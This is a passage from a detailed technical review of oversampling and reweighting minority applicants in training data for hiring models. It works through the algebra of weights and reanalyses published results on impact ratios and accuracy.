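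Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, express the tilt in log-odds, the logarithm of the number of passes per fail. In a logistic regression that includes group membership, reweighing shifts a group's predictions by the overall log-odds minus the group's own. In this pool, the shifts would be −0.43 for White applicants, +0.14 for Black applicants and +0.51 for Hispanic applicants. The overall pass rate is generally closest to the largest group's rate, so predictions for small groups shift most. In their simulations, a small group that started with the higher pass rate was harmed most.

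### Weights that reverse the gap

A developer may want a training impact ratio above 1. The simplest way is to leave all other records at 1 and weight only the minority applicants who passed. Let g be the group's own pass rate, s the White pass rate, r the target ratio and w the weight. The group's weighted pass rate is g·w / (g·w + 1 − g), and it has to equal r·s. Solving for w gives

w = r·s(1 − g) / [g(1 − r·s)]

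For passing Hispanic applicants, the weight at r = 1.2 is (0.72 × 0.63) / (0.37 × 0.28), or 4.4, and at r = 1.4 it is 8.9. For passing Black applicants, the two weights are 3.0 and 6.2. These weights match the average counts under oversampling, and the same upper limit on r applies. A ratio below the group's real one gives a weight below 1. To widen the gap to a ratio of 0.6, the researchers would have given passing Black applicants a weight of 0.66 instead of deleting 111 of them.

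Weights much closer to 1 can produce the same ratio if the developer adjusts every cell, as reweighing does. For a group with a target pass rate t, the weight is t/g for a pass and (1 − t)/(1 − g) for a fail. Setting t at 0.41 for White applicants and 0.57 for Black and Hispanic applicants gives r = 1.4 and keeps the three groups' combined pass rate at 0.50. The weights then range from 0.68 to 1.55.

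| Weights that give r = 1.4 | White pass | White fail | Black pass | Black fail | Hispanic pass | Hispanic fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only passing minority applicants weighted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.16 | 1.00 | 8.94 | 1.00 |
| All cells weighted, combined pass rate kept | 0.68 | 1.48 | 1.24 | 0.79 | 1.55 | 0.68 |

The second row also represents a weaker intervention, though both rows have the same training impact ratio. In the first, minority applicants have 5.25 passes per fail and White applicants have 1.5, a 3.5-fold difference. In the second, the figures are 1.34 and 0.69, a 1.9-fold difference. Once the target goes beyond parity, the training impact ratio does not fully describe the strength of the intervention, and two studies that both report 1.4 may have used rather different interventions.

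### Searching for weights

Reweighing calculates its weights from the data without checking how they affect the model. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) tests a genetic algorithm that instead searches for weights by trial and error. The algorithm starts with 20 random sets of weights between 0 and 2, with one weight for each combination of group and outcome. It fits a model with each set and scores the model on predictive performance and fairness. It then combines and slightly alters the better sets to make new ones, and repeats the cycle for 50 generations.

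Saini and colleagues compared these evolved weights with the Kamiran–Calders formula and with equal weights, using random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, in every case. The 11 data sets covered subjects such as heart disease, student grades, credit, reoffending and depression after childbirth. They ran each method 20 times per data set, with 1,000 model evaluations per run. From each run, they kept the models that no other model beat on both goals, and measured how much of the space of possible trade-offs those models covered.

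They repeated this for four pairs of goals. Predictive performance was either accuracy or AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Fairness was either the largest difference between groups' pass rates or a measure of how far a group's false negative rate differs from the overall rate. In hiring, a false negative would be an applicant who passed in the records but was rejected by the model.

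| Goals | Data sets on which evolved weights beat both alternatives | Estimated advantage over the fixed formula (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and pass-rate gap | 10 of 11 | 0.60 (0.47 to 0.72) |
| AUROC and pass-rate gap | 7 of 11 | 0.70 (0.55 to 0.82) |
| Accuracy and false negatives | 2 of 11 | 0.20 (0.05 to 0.35) |
| AUROC and false negatives | 5 of 11 | 0.06 (−0.09 to 0.21) |

The estimates are in the units of the researchers' statistical model, so only their relative sizes mean much. The fixed formula did no better than equal weights under any of the four pairs.

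Saini and colleagues use an example of six people to explain why the effect of reweighting depends on the fairness goal. The model accepts neither of the two people in group A and three of the four in group B, so the pass-rate gap is 0.75 and the accuracy is 0.67. After reweighting, it still accepts nobody from group A and accepts only one person from group B. The gap shrinks to 0.25 and accuracy is unchanged, but group A gains nothing. Gaps in the false negative rate are harder to close this way, because rejecting people who deserved to pass counts as an error.

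An employer measuring the impact ratio would see no improvement in that example, because zero divided by any positive number is still zero. An employer with a fixed number of places could not follow the strategy, because each White applicant it stopped passing would free a place for someone else. So the large advantage on pass-rate gaps is a poor guide to hiring.

The design of the comparison probably also exaggerates the advantage of the evolved weights. The two rival methods kept the same weights in all 1,000 evaluations and varied only the random seed, so their models clustered around one trade-off. The evolved weights could ignore passes, double them, or fall anywhere in between, so their models covered more of the space that the researchers were measuring. The result is good evidence that a search offers more choices than one formula does, but weaker evidence that the formula's own choice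 is bad.

### Tests on hiring data

Few researchers have compared weighting with the alternatives on hiring records. Only one of the ten data sets that Waller and colleagues list contains personnel records, and it has 118 rows from a firefighters' promotion exam. Saini and colleagues skipped it because most models fitted it perfectly. Hickman and colleagues tested copies of real applicants and synthetic applicants, but not weights. Since copying and weighting use the same fitting formula, their results with copies are the best available guide to what weights would do for the same applicants.

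In the most direct recent test, a Technical University of Vienna thesis titled *Fairness in public screening models for hiring tasks*, Loos (2026) trained three models on 1,730 synthetic CVs. The pass labels came from a fixed scoring rule that ignored gender and other sensitive traits. All three models still disadvantaged women. Among candidates qualified under the rule, women's pass rates were 27 to 46 percentage points below men's, which Loos attributes to the men and women having worked in different sectors.

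Reweighing had no effect on XGBoost, a model built from many small decision trees. It narrowed the gap modestly in BERT, a general language model, and widened it in JobBERT, a version adapted to job-related text. Loos's explanation is that the bias lay in how the models represented the CVs, whereas the weights can correct only for how often each group passed. Changing some of the labels worked much better, cutting the gap by up to 77% for XGBoost. In this data set, however, the original labels were correct by construction, so every changed label trained the model on a wrong answer about an applicant's qualifications.

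## Why equal pass rates in training do not equalise the model's selections

Copying or reweighting training examples can raise a group's pass rate in the training data to a chosen target, but it doesn't determine whom the model selects. Kamiran and Calders describe their weights as making the training data free of discrimination, which is a weaker claim than saying the model is free of it. Because the trained model doesn't use race to score applicants, extra weight on Black applicants who passed can help a new Black applicant only if the predictors distinguish Black applicants who passed from other people who passed. Some short algebra shows how much it can help.

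### What extra weight does to the odds

Odds are the number of passes per fail, so a pass rate of 80% means odds of 4. Take all the training applicants who share one set of predictor values, x. Suppose that a of them are majority applicants who passed, b are minority applicants who passed, and f are applicants of either group who failed. A model that is flexible enough and has enough data will estimate the odds of passing at x as (a + b)/f. If each passing minority applicant has weight w, the estimate becomes (a + w·b)/f. Dividing the new odds by the old gives

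factor = (a + w·b) / (a + b) = 1 + (w − 1)·P(minority | x, passed)

The last term, P(minority | x, passed), is b/(a + b), the minority share of people with predictor values x who passed. The terms for people who failed cancel because their weight hasn't changed. If there are several minority groups, each adds its own term.

The factor depends on an applicant's answers, not their race, so a White applicant and a Black applicant with identical answers get the same boost. It always lies between 1 and w, so copying raises everyone's estimated odds, though only slightly for people whose answers are rare among minority applicants who passed.

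If the predictors carry no information about group, the minority share is the same at every x, and so is the factor. In the service-industry pool, Black applicants account for 26.4% of the passes and Hispanic applicants for 14.3%, and parity requires weights of 1.76 and 2.55 respectively. The factor is therefore 1 + 0.76 × 0.264 + 1.55 × 0.143 = 1.42. An estimated probability of 0.50 rises to 0.59, but the ranking of applicants does not change because the factor is the same for everyone. An employer with a fixed number of places would choose the same people as before.

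Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved that changing the overall pass rate multiplies every applicant's correct odds of passing by the same number, provided the mix of people among the passes, and among the fails, stays the same. Copying only minority applicants who passed changes the mix among the passes, and any reordering of applicants comes from that change. Elkan also argued that changing the balance of passes and fails has little effect on standard learning methods, and recommended training on the data as they are and adjusting the cut-off afterwards.

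In medical data, oversampling can shift the level of the scores substantially while barely changing the ranking. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, trained clinical risk models on ten data sets covering 605,842 patients, with and without copying cases of the rarer outcome until they made up half of the training data. Copying changed the AUROC by a median of −0.002. In one data set, 11.1% of patients had obstructive coronary artery disease, so balancing should multiply the odds by 8, a shift of 2.08 in log-odds. The logistic regression fitted to the balanced data overestimated risk by 2.08 in log-odds, while the one fitted to the original data had almost no such error. Both had an AUROC of 0.76. The researchers copied cases without regard to group, so their results apply only to the uniform part of the effect.

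The derivation is exact for weights, holds on average for random copies, and is only a guide for synthetic applicants. SMOTE creates applicants by interpolating between real ones, so it changes which predictor values occur among the passes as well as how often each one counts. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, applied the standard correction for a changed base rate to models trained with SMOTE. The average gap between estimated probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.090 before the correction and 0.096 after it, so the correction did not remove the distortion.

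### Two groups and one predictor

Suppose 1,000 majority and 1,000 minority applicants each have a survey score that is either high or low. The score is high for 60% of the majority and 40% of the minority. The employer passes 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers, whatever their group. The pass rates are 56% for the majority and 44% for the minority, so the impact ratio in the labels is 0.79.

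A model trained on these decisions ranks high scorers first. The 1,000 high scorers are half of the applicants, so an employer that takes the top half passes 600 majority and 400 minority applicants. The model impact ratio is 0.40/0.60, or 0.67.

Equalising the pass rates in training requires giving each passing minority applicant a weight of 1.62. Minority applicants make up 0.4 of the passes among high scorers (320 of 800) and 0.6 among low scorers (120 of 200). The weighting therefore raises the odds of passing from 4 to 4.99 for high scorers and from 0.25 to 0.34 for low scorers. Low scorers gain proportionally more because a larger share of them belong to the minority, but their odds of passing are still much lower.

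As w grows without limit, the ratio between the two odds falls from 16 towards 16 × 0.4/0.6, or 10.7, so it never reaches 1. The employer therefore picks the same 1,000 people however many copies are added, and the model impact ratio stays at 0.67 even when the training impact ratio is 1.4 or 1.6.

The same example shows why equal headcounts do so little. A developer who gives extra weight to all minority applicants, both passes and fails, multiplies the odds of a pass by the factor above and divides them by the matching factor for fails. Among high scorers, minority applicants make up 0.4 of the passes and 0.4 of the fails (80 of 200), so the two factors cancel. They cancel wherever the employer passes both groups at the same rate among applicants with the same predictors. This is consistent with the tiny gain from equal headcounts in the hiring study.

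### Adding a predictor that reveals group

Now suppose that the model also records whether an applicant mentions living on the east side of the city. Sixty per cent of minority applicants do and 20% of majority applicants do, at every score. The employer has always ignored it, so a model trained on the raw decisions ignores it too. With a weight of 1.62 on passing minority applicants, that changes:

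| Score and address | Majority applicants | Minority applicants | Minority share of those who passed | Estimated probability before | Estimated probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, east side | 120 | 240 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| High, elsewhere | 480 | 160 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Low, east side | 80 | 360 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Low, elsewhere | 320 | 240 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

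The model now gives higher scores for an east-side address, even though address had no bearing on the employer's decisions. This effect comes entirely from the copies, which made east-side applicants look more successful than they were.

Whether this changes who is selected depends on the number of places. An employer taking the top half still takes all 1,000 high scorers, so the model impact ratio stays at 0.67. An employer taking the top tenth has 200 places. Before the copying, the 1,000 high scorers tied for them, and a random draw would give about 120 places to the majority and 80 to the minority, also a ratio of 0.67. After the copying, the 360 high scorers from the east side rank first, and a random draw among them would give about 67 places to the majority and 133 to the minority, a ratio of 2.0. Any weight above 1 would have the same result, because even a slight credit breaks the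 tie.

Real scores rarely tie, so in practice the effect builds up more gradually, as applicants overtake others whose scores were only slightly higher. Still, the example shows that a single change to the training data can leave the model impact ratio unchanged at one cut-off and reverse the gap at another.

A predictor can matter in this way even if it is equally common in both groups, provided its relationship to passing differs between them. Suppose that half of each group gives long interview answers. White applicants pass 80% of the time with long answers and 40% with short ones, while Black applicants pass 46% of the time with either. If there are equal numbers of White and Black applicants, Black applicants make up 37% of the passes among people with long answers and 53% among people with short ones. Extra weight on passing Black applicants will then favour short answers, because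 the effect of the weight depends on the make-up of the people who passed at each set of predictor values.

### How far the predictors can carry the effect

The predictors in a real hiring model reveal group only partly. Take two applicants in the service-industry pool. Among people who passed with answers like the first applicant's, 40% are Black and 20% Hispanic. Among those with answers like the second's, the figures are 15% and 8%. With the parity weights, the odds rise by a factor of 1.61 for the first and 1.24 for the second, so the first gains on the second by 30%. If the first applicant's estimated probability was 0.50 in the original model, that is enough to overtake someone with similar answers to the second who was at 0.55, but not someone at 0.60. (The shares here are invented, since only the weights come from the pool.)

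Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, studied the same limit with a different remedy, a training constraint on the gap between groups. Their models had no access to group when scoring. In one simulation, past hiring depended only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. The model was also given hair length, which had not affected past decisions. The constrained model nearly equalised hiring rates by favouring long hair, and several experienced women with short hair were rejected as a result.

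The method had weaker clues about group in real data. Lipton and colleagues simulated past bias in about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science by turning a quarter of the women's acceptances into rejections. The remaining information, such as country of origin and research interests, predicted gender only a little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.59. The unconstrained model had an impact ratio of 0.71, and the constrained model reached at most 0.78. Separate cut-offs for men and women could produce almost any ratio. Approximations in the method may explain part of this limit, but weak clues about group would also limit what copying applicants can achieve.

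Copying adjusts scores according to probable group membership, and so does the most accurate rule within a given limit on the gap. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) shows that this rule adjusts each person's cut-off by a weighted sum of the probabilities of belonging to each group, whether or not it can use group directly. Zhang and colleagues say such models have an incentive to "guess" an applicant's group, and prove that this leads to predictive bias. With copying, the developer usually chooses the strength of the adjustment by looking at the labels, and a training impact ratio of 1 does not generally produce a ratio of 1 in the model's selections. To reach a particular model impact ratio, a developer would have to increase the weight step by step and measure the selections on held-back applicants each time, and in the example with one predictor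 no weight would be enough.

The whole effect also depends on group differences in the predictors persisting, which Hickman and colleagues call an assumption. If next year's majority applicants mention the east side as often as minority applicants do, the credit for mentioning it will no longer favour either group.

### Why the gap can survive even when the model sees group

Ionescu and colleagues gave their simulated models a group column, and reweighing still removed only about half of the gap in positive predictions, so hiding group from the model is not the only obstacle. The gap fell from 3.8 to 1.7 percentage points when one group was less likely to have the positive outcome, and from 4.1 to 2.1 when that group was more likely to have it.

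The set-up of the simulation explains the remainder. In the second case, the groups' outcome rates were 13.5% and 10%, a difference of 0.34 in log-odds. Among people with the same values on the other predictors, the groups differed by 0.70. The raw difference is smaller because averaging over people with very different chances of the outcome shrinks it. Reweighing equalises the raw rates, so it shifts the groups' scores relative to each other by 0.34 and leaves a difference of 0.36.

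Those models had a group column. Ionescu and colleagues caution that the effect may differ when a model has only predictors that correlate with group, as is normal in US hiring.

### A fixed number of places

Most hiring stages have a limited number of places or interview slots, so the employer selects by rank. A uniform rise in scores changes who is selected only if the employer instead passes everyone above a set probability.

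In the example with one predictor, a weight just above 6 lifts the low scorers' estimated probability past 0.5. The training impact ratio is then about 1.47. If the employer passes everyone above 0.5, all 2,000 applicants pass and the model impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 1. It rises only because the employer no longer rejects anyone, and the model is no better at finding minority applicants it used to miss. If the employer has 1,000 places, the ratio stays at 0.67.

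Less extreme versions are easier to overlook. In the earlier bell-curve illustration, 60% of White and 46% of Black applicants pass. If all scores rise by the same amount, so that 80% of White applicants pass, about 69% of Black applicants will pass. The impact ratio rises from 0.77 to 0.86, but the ranking does not change. An employer could get the same result by lowering the cut-off on the original model.

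When places are limited, each additional minority applicant who passes displaces someone else. To reach parity in the two-group example, the employer would have to replace 100 high-scoring majority applicants with 100 low-scoring minority applicants. The model would have to rank some applicants with original odds of 0.25 above others with odds of 4.

Hickman and colleagues selected test applicants by rank, so their model impact ratios could change only if applicants' ranks changed, not if all scores rose equally. This is a harder test to pass than the fixed 0.5 cut-off that Ionescu and colleagues used, and it is closer to how a recruiter with a fixed number of interviews would use a model. Selecting by rank is also one reason to expect the modest effect that Hickman and colleagues measured.

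### Whether a more accurate model would respond less

Hickman and colleagues suggest that the low accuracy of their models may have enlarged the effect of oversampling, and that more accurate models might respond less. They did not test this, but the algebra makes it plausible. Since the factor lies between 1 and the largest weight, two applicants whose original odds differ by a ratio greater than that weight cannot swap ranks. At parity in the service-industry pool, the largest weight is 2.55, so an applicant with an estimated probability of 0.60 cannot fall behind anyone who started below 0.37. An accurate model spreads its estimates towards 0 and 1, which leaves fewer pairs of applicants close enough to swap, while a weak model bunches them near the average, where a small increase can move someone past many others.

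The algebra does not prove the suggestion, though, because predictors that improve accuracy may also reveal more about group membership. Adding cognitive tests, a possibility that Hickman and colleagues mention, could both spread the scores out and make group membership easier to predict, so the net effect would depend on the data.

The comparison within their study doesn't settle it either. Oversampling affected the models that used survey scores more than the ones that used interview transcripts. The survey models were less accurate, which would explain the larger effect if the suggestion is right. But they also had lower impact ratios before any oversampling, which indicates that survey scores were more closely related to group than the interview predictors were, and that would also make the models respond more.

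The trained models may also not have followed the formula closely because it assumes a model that can learn the true pass rate at every combination of predictor values. In the hiring study, most combinations occur once or never. Logistic regression fits a single set of coefficients to everyone, and other algorithms may overfit to the copied applicants. Effects like these could explain some of the measured movement.

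A more direct test would be to take only the applicants who passed and train a second model to predict their group from the same predictors, as Lipton and colleagues did for gender. If the derivation describes what happened, oversampling should have changed the selections most where the second model predicted group most accurately and the scores were most tightly bunched.

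## What 9,702 hiring models showed

Hickman and colleagues found that equalising pass rates in the training data raised the average model's impact ratio by 0.01 to 0.03 and changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point. Both effects were larger when they reversed the gap in pass rates, but even then the most accurate models had impact ratios just below four-fifths.

### How the models add up

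The researchers used 14 sets of predictors. Two came from the survey, whose 16 scales they scored either as raw points or as percentiles against the vendor's norms. Six came from the interviews, one for each way of turning transcripts into numbers, and six more combined those interview predictors with the raw survey scores. They paired each set with each of 11 algorithms, which made 154 pairings. They trained each pairing once on the original data and 20 times on resampled data, once for each combination of five training impact ratios, real or synthetic additions, and equal or unequal group sizes. That made 3,234 models for each of the three choices of test part, or 9,702 in total.

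Latent semantic indexing (LSI), the text method that matters most for the results, is a 1990 technique that finds words that tend to occur in the same documents. Here it reduced each transcript to scores on 50 underlying themes.

The models varied a lot in quality. On the original data, random forests and gradient boosting, which both combine many decision trees, agreed with the employer about 65% of the time on average, compared with 57% for nearest neighbours. Newer text methods had no clear advantage. DistilBERT averaged 0.64, the same as simple phrase counts and slightly below dictionary shares (0.65).

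Every model was trained and scored on the same 2,501 people, so if that applicant pool was unusual, having many models does little to correct for it. The researchers published the output of all the models but not the applicants' records, which are proprietary, so outsiders can recheck the averages but can't refit the models.

### Average results when half the applicants pass

For the main comparison, the researchers passed the half of the test applicants with the highest estimated probabilities, close to the employer's own pass rate of 49.4%. Each cell below gives average accuracy, then the average non-White/White model impact ratio.

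| Predictors | Original data | Training impact ratio 1.0 | Training impact ratio 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey scores | 0.568 / 0.736 | 0.560 / 0.768 | 0.544 / 0.854 |
| Interview transcripts | 0.625 / 0.844 | 0.627 / 0.853 | 0.611 / 0.891 |
| Both | 0.633 / 0.782 | 0.628 / 0.799 | 0.613 / 0.850 |

Weak models raise the average impact ratio, because a model that ranked applicants at random would have a ratio near 1 and an accuracy of 0.50. Interview models averaged 0.844 before any resampling, which is above the four-fifths threshold, but that average includes many models that no employer would use.

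Survey models are an exception because they predicted poorly and still had a wide gap. Their average accuracy was 0.568, lower than the roughly 0.58 an employer would get by passing every White applicant and failing everyone else.

The non-White figures also include applicants whom the researchers never resampled. About a quarter of non-White applicants were Asian, multiracial or from smaller groups, and only Black and Hispanic applicants were copied or imitated. The ratios for those two groups are therefore a cleaner test:

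| Predictors | Black/White: original data | 1.0 | 1.4 | Hispanic/White: original data | 1.0 | 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey scores | 0.692 | 0.745 | 0.844 | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.849 |
| Interview transcripts | 0.869 | 0.884 | 0.928 | 0.795 | 0.795 | 0.831 |
| Both | 0.798 | 0.825 | 0.884 | 0.739 | 0.747 | 0.793 |

Parity in the training data meant raising the ratio for Black applicants from 0.77 to 1, an increase of 0.23. The models' own ratio for Black applicants rose by 0.053 with survey scores, 0.015 with interviews and 0.027 with both. For Hispanic applicants, the training ratio had to rise further, from 0.62 to 1, but the models' ratio rose less, by 0.018 with survey scores and 0.008 with both, and did not change with interviews. Hispanic applicants also gained less than Black applicants at a training ratio of 1.4, although the researchers counted each passing Hispanic applicant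 more times. The predictors may identify Hispanic applicants less clearly, which would explain the smaller gains, but nobody has tested this.

One figure in the second table differs from the published one. For models with both kinds of predictor at 1.4, Hickman and colleagues give a Black/White ratio of 0.844, and the journal version in Zhang and colleagues repeats it. The supplement reports ratios for the same models of 0.873 without equal group sizes and 0.895 with them, which average 0.884. Splitting the models by real and synthetic additions gives 0.886 and 0.883, which also average about 0.884. The published 0.844 looks like a copying error, since it matches the survey models' figure at 1.4.

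The slip affects one statement in the paper. The researchers write that, with both kinds of predictor, the Black/White ratio rose by 0.06 between training ratios of 0.6 and 1.4, the least of any group. With the corrected figure, it rose by 0.10, the most of any group. It also rose the most with the other two predictor sets.

On average, the model ratio rises somewhat faster at higher training ratios, though Hickman and colleagues describe the relationship as linear. Among survey models, raising the training ratio from 0.6 to 0.8 increased the non-White model ratio by 0.019, while raising it from 1.2 to 1.4 increased it by 0.047. This happens because of the number of copies. A passing Black applicant counts 1.1 times on average at a training ratio of 0.8 and 6.2 times at 1.4.

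The training ratio also had little influence compared with everything else that differed between models. Across the resampled models, its correlation with the non-White/White model ratio was 0.42 for survey scores, 0.18 for interviews and 0.24 for both combined, so a linear relationship accounts for about 18%, 3% and 6% of the variation, respectively. Most of the rest came from the choice of algorithm and predictors and from which applicants were in the test set.

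On average, interview models trained on the original data agreed with the employer on 62.2% of White applicants, 62.3% of Black applicants and 63.6% of Hispanic applicants. Passing every White applicant would have matched 60% of the employer's past decisions, and failing every Hispanic applicant would have matched 63%. The equivalent figure for Black applicants is 54%, so they are the only group for which the average interview model was clearly more accurate than passing or failing everyone.

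### The models an employer would pick

Because an employer that had tried all 154 pairings would normally keep the most accurate one, Hickman and colleagues report the best model for each kind of predictor separately. For survey scores, it was logistic regression. For interviews, it was ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large coefficients, applied to the 50 LSI scores. The best model overall applied linear discriminant analysis, another linear method, to the survey scores and those 50 LSI scores together.

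| Model | Training data | Accuracy | Non-White/White | Black/White | Hispanic/White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's own decisions | | | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Best survey model | Original | 0.602 | 0.669 | 0.627 | 0.674 |
| | 1.0 | 0.587 | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.720 |
| Best interview model | Original | 0.696 | 0.695 | 0.712 | 0.625 |
| | 1.0 | 0.697 | 0.716 | 0.742 | 0.647 |
| Best model with both | Original | 0.706 | 0.688 | 0.715 | 0.611 |
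| | 1.0 | 0.693 | 0.719 | 0.747 | 0.649 |

All three models trained on the original data had a wider non-White/White gap than the employer's own decisions. Oversampling to parity raised the best model's ratio from 0.688 to 0.719, the same as the employer's. For Black applicants, the model was still worse than the employer, at 0.747 against 0.77. Parity training therefore mainly undid the extra gap that this model had introduced.

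Reversing the gap in the training data had a larger effect. At a training impact ratio of 1.4, the best model's non-White impact ratio rose by 0.100 to 0.788 compared with training on the original data, and its accuracy fell by 0.027 to 0.679. The best interview model's ratio rose by 0.091 to 0.786, and its accuracy fell by 0.006 to 0.690.

Neither reached 0.80, and the four-fifths rule is harder to meet because it applies to each group separately. The best model's Hispanic ratio was 0.611 on the original data, so it would have to rise by 0.189 to comply. That is nearly twice the gain for non-White applicants as a whole, and Hispanic applicants gained less than Black applicants on average. An employer relying on oversampling alone would very probably still fail the rule for Hispanic applicants.

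Some of the best model's lead is probably luck. With 2,501 test decisions, the standard error of a single model's accuracy is about 0.9 percentage points, and 24 of the 154 pairings had an accuracy that rounds to 0.69 or better. The researchers seem to have picked the best model by its score on the original data, so that score is probably inflated by luck. The oversampled versions of the same pairing weren't selected this way. I expect part of the 1.3-point loss at parity comes from that inflated starting score rather than from oversampling, though much of the luck would carry over because the test applicants were the same.

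### Decisions per 1,000 applicants

Differences of 0.03 are easier to judge as numbers of people. Suppose the model passes 500 of 1,000 applicants with the same racial mix as the pool, 366 White and 634 non-White. A non-White/White ratio of pass rates of 0.688 then means that 62% of White applicants and 43% of non-White applicants pass.

| Model | Training data | Non-White applicants who pass | Decisions that match the employer's |
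|---|---|---|---|
| Best model with both | Original | 272 | 706 |
| | 1.0 | 277 | 693 |
| | 1.4 | 289 | 679 |
| Best interview model | Original | 273 | 696 |
| | 1.0 | 277 | 697 |
| | 1.4 | 288 | 690 |

About 290 non-White applicants would have to pass for a non-White ratio of 0.80, and 317 for equal pass rates. At 1.4, both models are one or two people short of 290 and nearly 30 short of 317.

When the number of passes is fixed, replacing someone the employer passed with someone the employer failed creates two mismatches. The best model lost 27 matches at 1.4, so about 13 or 14 fewer of its 500 selections are people the employer had passed (336 or 337 instead of 350). The comparison is only with the employer's past decisions, so it doesn't measure whether the replacements would be worse hires.

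At parity, the best model moved about five places from White to non-White applicants. Even if all of those swaps had gone against the employer's decisions, the model would have lost only about 11 matches, but it lost 13. Some of the loss must therefore have come from reshuffling applicants within the same group, which does not change the impact ratio.

The interview model lost far fewer matches for each place it moved. At 1.4 it moved about 15 places and lost only six matches, a net loss of three people whom the employer had passed. The loss can be this small because the people who change places are mostly close to the cut-off, where the model gives them almost the same predicted chance of passing.

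The accuracy lost for a given gain in the impact ratio varied by model and type of data. At a training ratio of 1.4, each 0.10 gain in the non-White impact ratio lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points for the best model and 0.7 for the best interview model. For the average model, the drop was 2.0 points with survey scores, 3.0 with interviews and 2.9 with both. The average interview model probably lost more accuracy than the best one because the average includes nearest neighbours and single decision trees, which tend to memorise copied applicants.

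### Synthetic applicants and equal group sizes

Whether the added applicants were real or synthetic made almost no difference to the impact ratio. The correlation between using synthetic applicants and the model ratio ran from −0.03 to 0.05, depending on the predictors and the group. The supplement that Hickman and colleagues published does show a difference in accuracy at high training ratios:

| Predictors, training ratio 1.4 | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, synthetic | Non-White/White, real | Non-White/White, synthetic |
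|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey scores | 0.543 | 0.546 | 0.855 | 0.853 |
| Interview transcripts | 0.618 | 0.605 | 0.891 | 0.890 |
| Both | 0.619 | 0.608 | 0.853 | 0.847 |

With interview predictors, copying real applicants lowered accuracy by 0.7 points relative to the original data, while adding synthetic applicants lowered it by 2.0 points for the same impact ratio. With interview and survey predictors combined, the losses were 1.4 and 2.5 points. Survey scores alone, which have only 16 predictors, showed no such penalty. This fits the concern about blending transcripts that have many predictors, although the researchers did not investigate the cause. Employers using interview text have good reason to copy real applicants rather than add synthetic ones.

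Equalising group sizes raised the non-White ratio by about 0.01 on average, and by more than that only at the extreme ratio of 1.4. There the gain was 0.018 with survey scores, 0.017 with interviews and 0.024 with both, and accuracy was the same to within 0.001. At parity, the gains were 0.006, zero and 0.003. Equalising sizes at 1.4 also changes how many applicants the developer copies and deletes, which may explain the extra gain as much as equal representation does.

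### Selecting only the top tenth

At the stricter cut-off, the model passes only the highest-scoring 10% of test applicants, as an employer might at a later, more competitive stage. Accuracy at this cut-off ranges only from about 0.505 for a random ranking to about 0.606 for a perfect one, because the employer passed far more than 10% of applicants.

Accuracy in that band converts directly into the share of selected applicants who had also passed the employer's own screen. An accuracy of 0.540, for example, means that about 67 of every 100 people selected had passed, compared with 49 for a random ranking.

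| Predictors | Training data | Accuracy | Employer passes among 100 selected | Non-White/White | Black/White | Hispanic/White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey scores | Original | 0.523 | 59 | 0.593 | 0.561 | 0.585 |
| | 1.0 | 0.520 | 57 | 0.630 | 0.620 | 0.615 |
| | 1.4 | 0.514 | 54 | 0.784 | 0.808 | 0.756 |
| Interview transcripts | Original | 0.540 | 67 | 0.729 | 0.753 | 0.690 |
| | 1.0 | 0.541 | 68 | 0.756 | 0.815 | 0.685 |
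| | 1.4 | 0.534 | 64 | 0.825 | 0.897 | 0.739 |
| Both | 1.0 | 0.543 | 69 | 0.654 | 0.694 | 0.609 |
| | 1.4 | 0.537 | 66 | 0.752 | 0.819 | 0.675 |

The gaps are wider than at the lenient cut-off, as expected from the arithmetic of selection ratios, and oversampling changes them more. The average survey model's non-White ratio rose by 0.191 at 1.4, compared with 0.118 when half of applicants pass. The change in who is selected is modest. Of 100 people selected from 1,000 applicants, about 58 would be non-White instead of 51.

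The average survey model was 1.8 points better than a random ranking when trained on the original data and 0.9 points better at 1.4, so it lost half of its small advantage. The average interview model kept more than four-fifths of its advantage.

These figures are noisier than those for the top half. Each test part had about 833 applicants, so the top tenth is about 83 people, and selecting one more Hispanic applicant would raise the Hispanic/White ratio by about 0.05. In the interview models, parity training lowered that ratio from 0.690 to 0.685, a change far too small to interpret.

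The supplement is also missing results for models with both kinds of predictor trained on the original data, so there is no proper baseline for the effect of oversampling on these models. The nearest substitute is a training ratio of 0.8, where the non-White ratio was 0.621. At a training ratio of 1.4, the rows for real and synthetic additions to these models' training data have nearly identical figures that do not average to the overall result, so one row is probably a duplicate.

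### The cost at parity and beyond it

Hickman and colleagues state in their title that oversampling reduces adverse impact slightly "but also reduces model accuracy". Their tables support this for a training ratio of 1.4, where accuracy fell by between 0.6 and 2.7 points in all three sets of averages and in both of the best models for which they report it.

At parity, average accuracy fell by 0.8 points with survey scores and 0.5 with both kinds of predictor, but rose by 0.2 with interviews. Among the best models, it fell by 1.5 points with survey scores and 1.3 with both, and rose by 0.1 with interviews. An employer that equalised pass rates and used only interview transcripts would have lost no measurable accuracy, but its non-White ratio would have risen only from 0.695 to 0.716.

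Accuracy differences of 0.005 are hard to interpret. The interview models' average accuracy rose from 0.625 to 0.630 when the researchers set the training ratio to 0.6, which widened the gap, and it was also 0.630 at 0.8. The most likely explanation is a side effect of resampling unrelated to fairness. If such side effects can change accuracy by 0.005, a loss of the same size at parity is weak evidence of a trade-off. The steady decline as the ratio rose above 0.8, through 0.627 and 0.620 to 0.611, is better evidence that the loss is real and grows with the training ratio.

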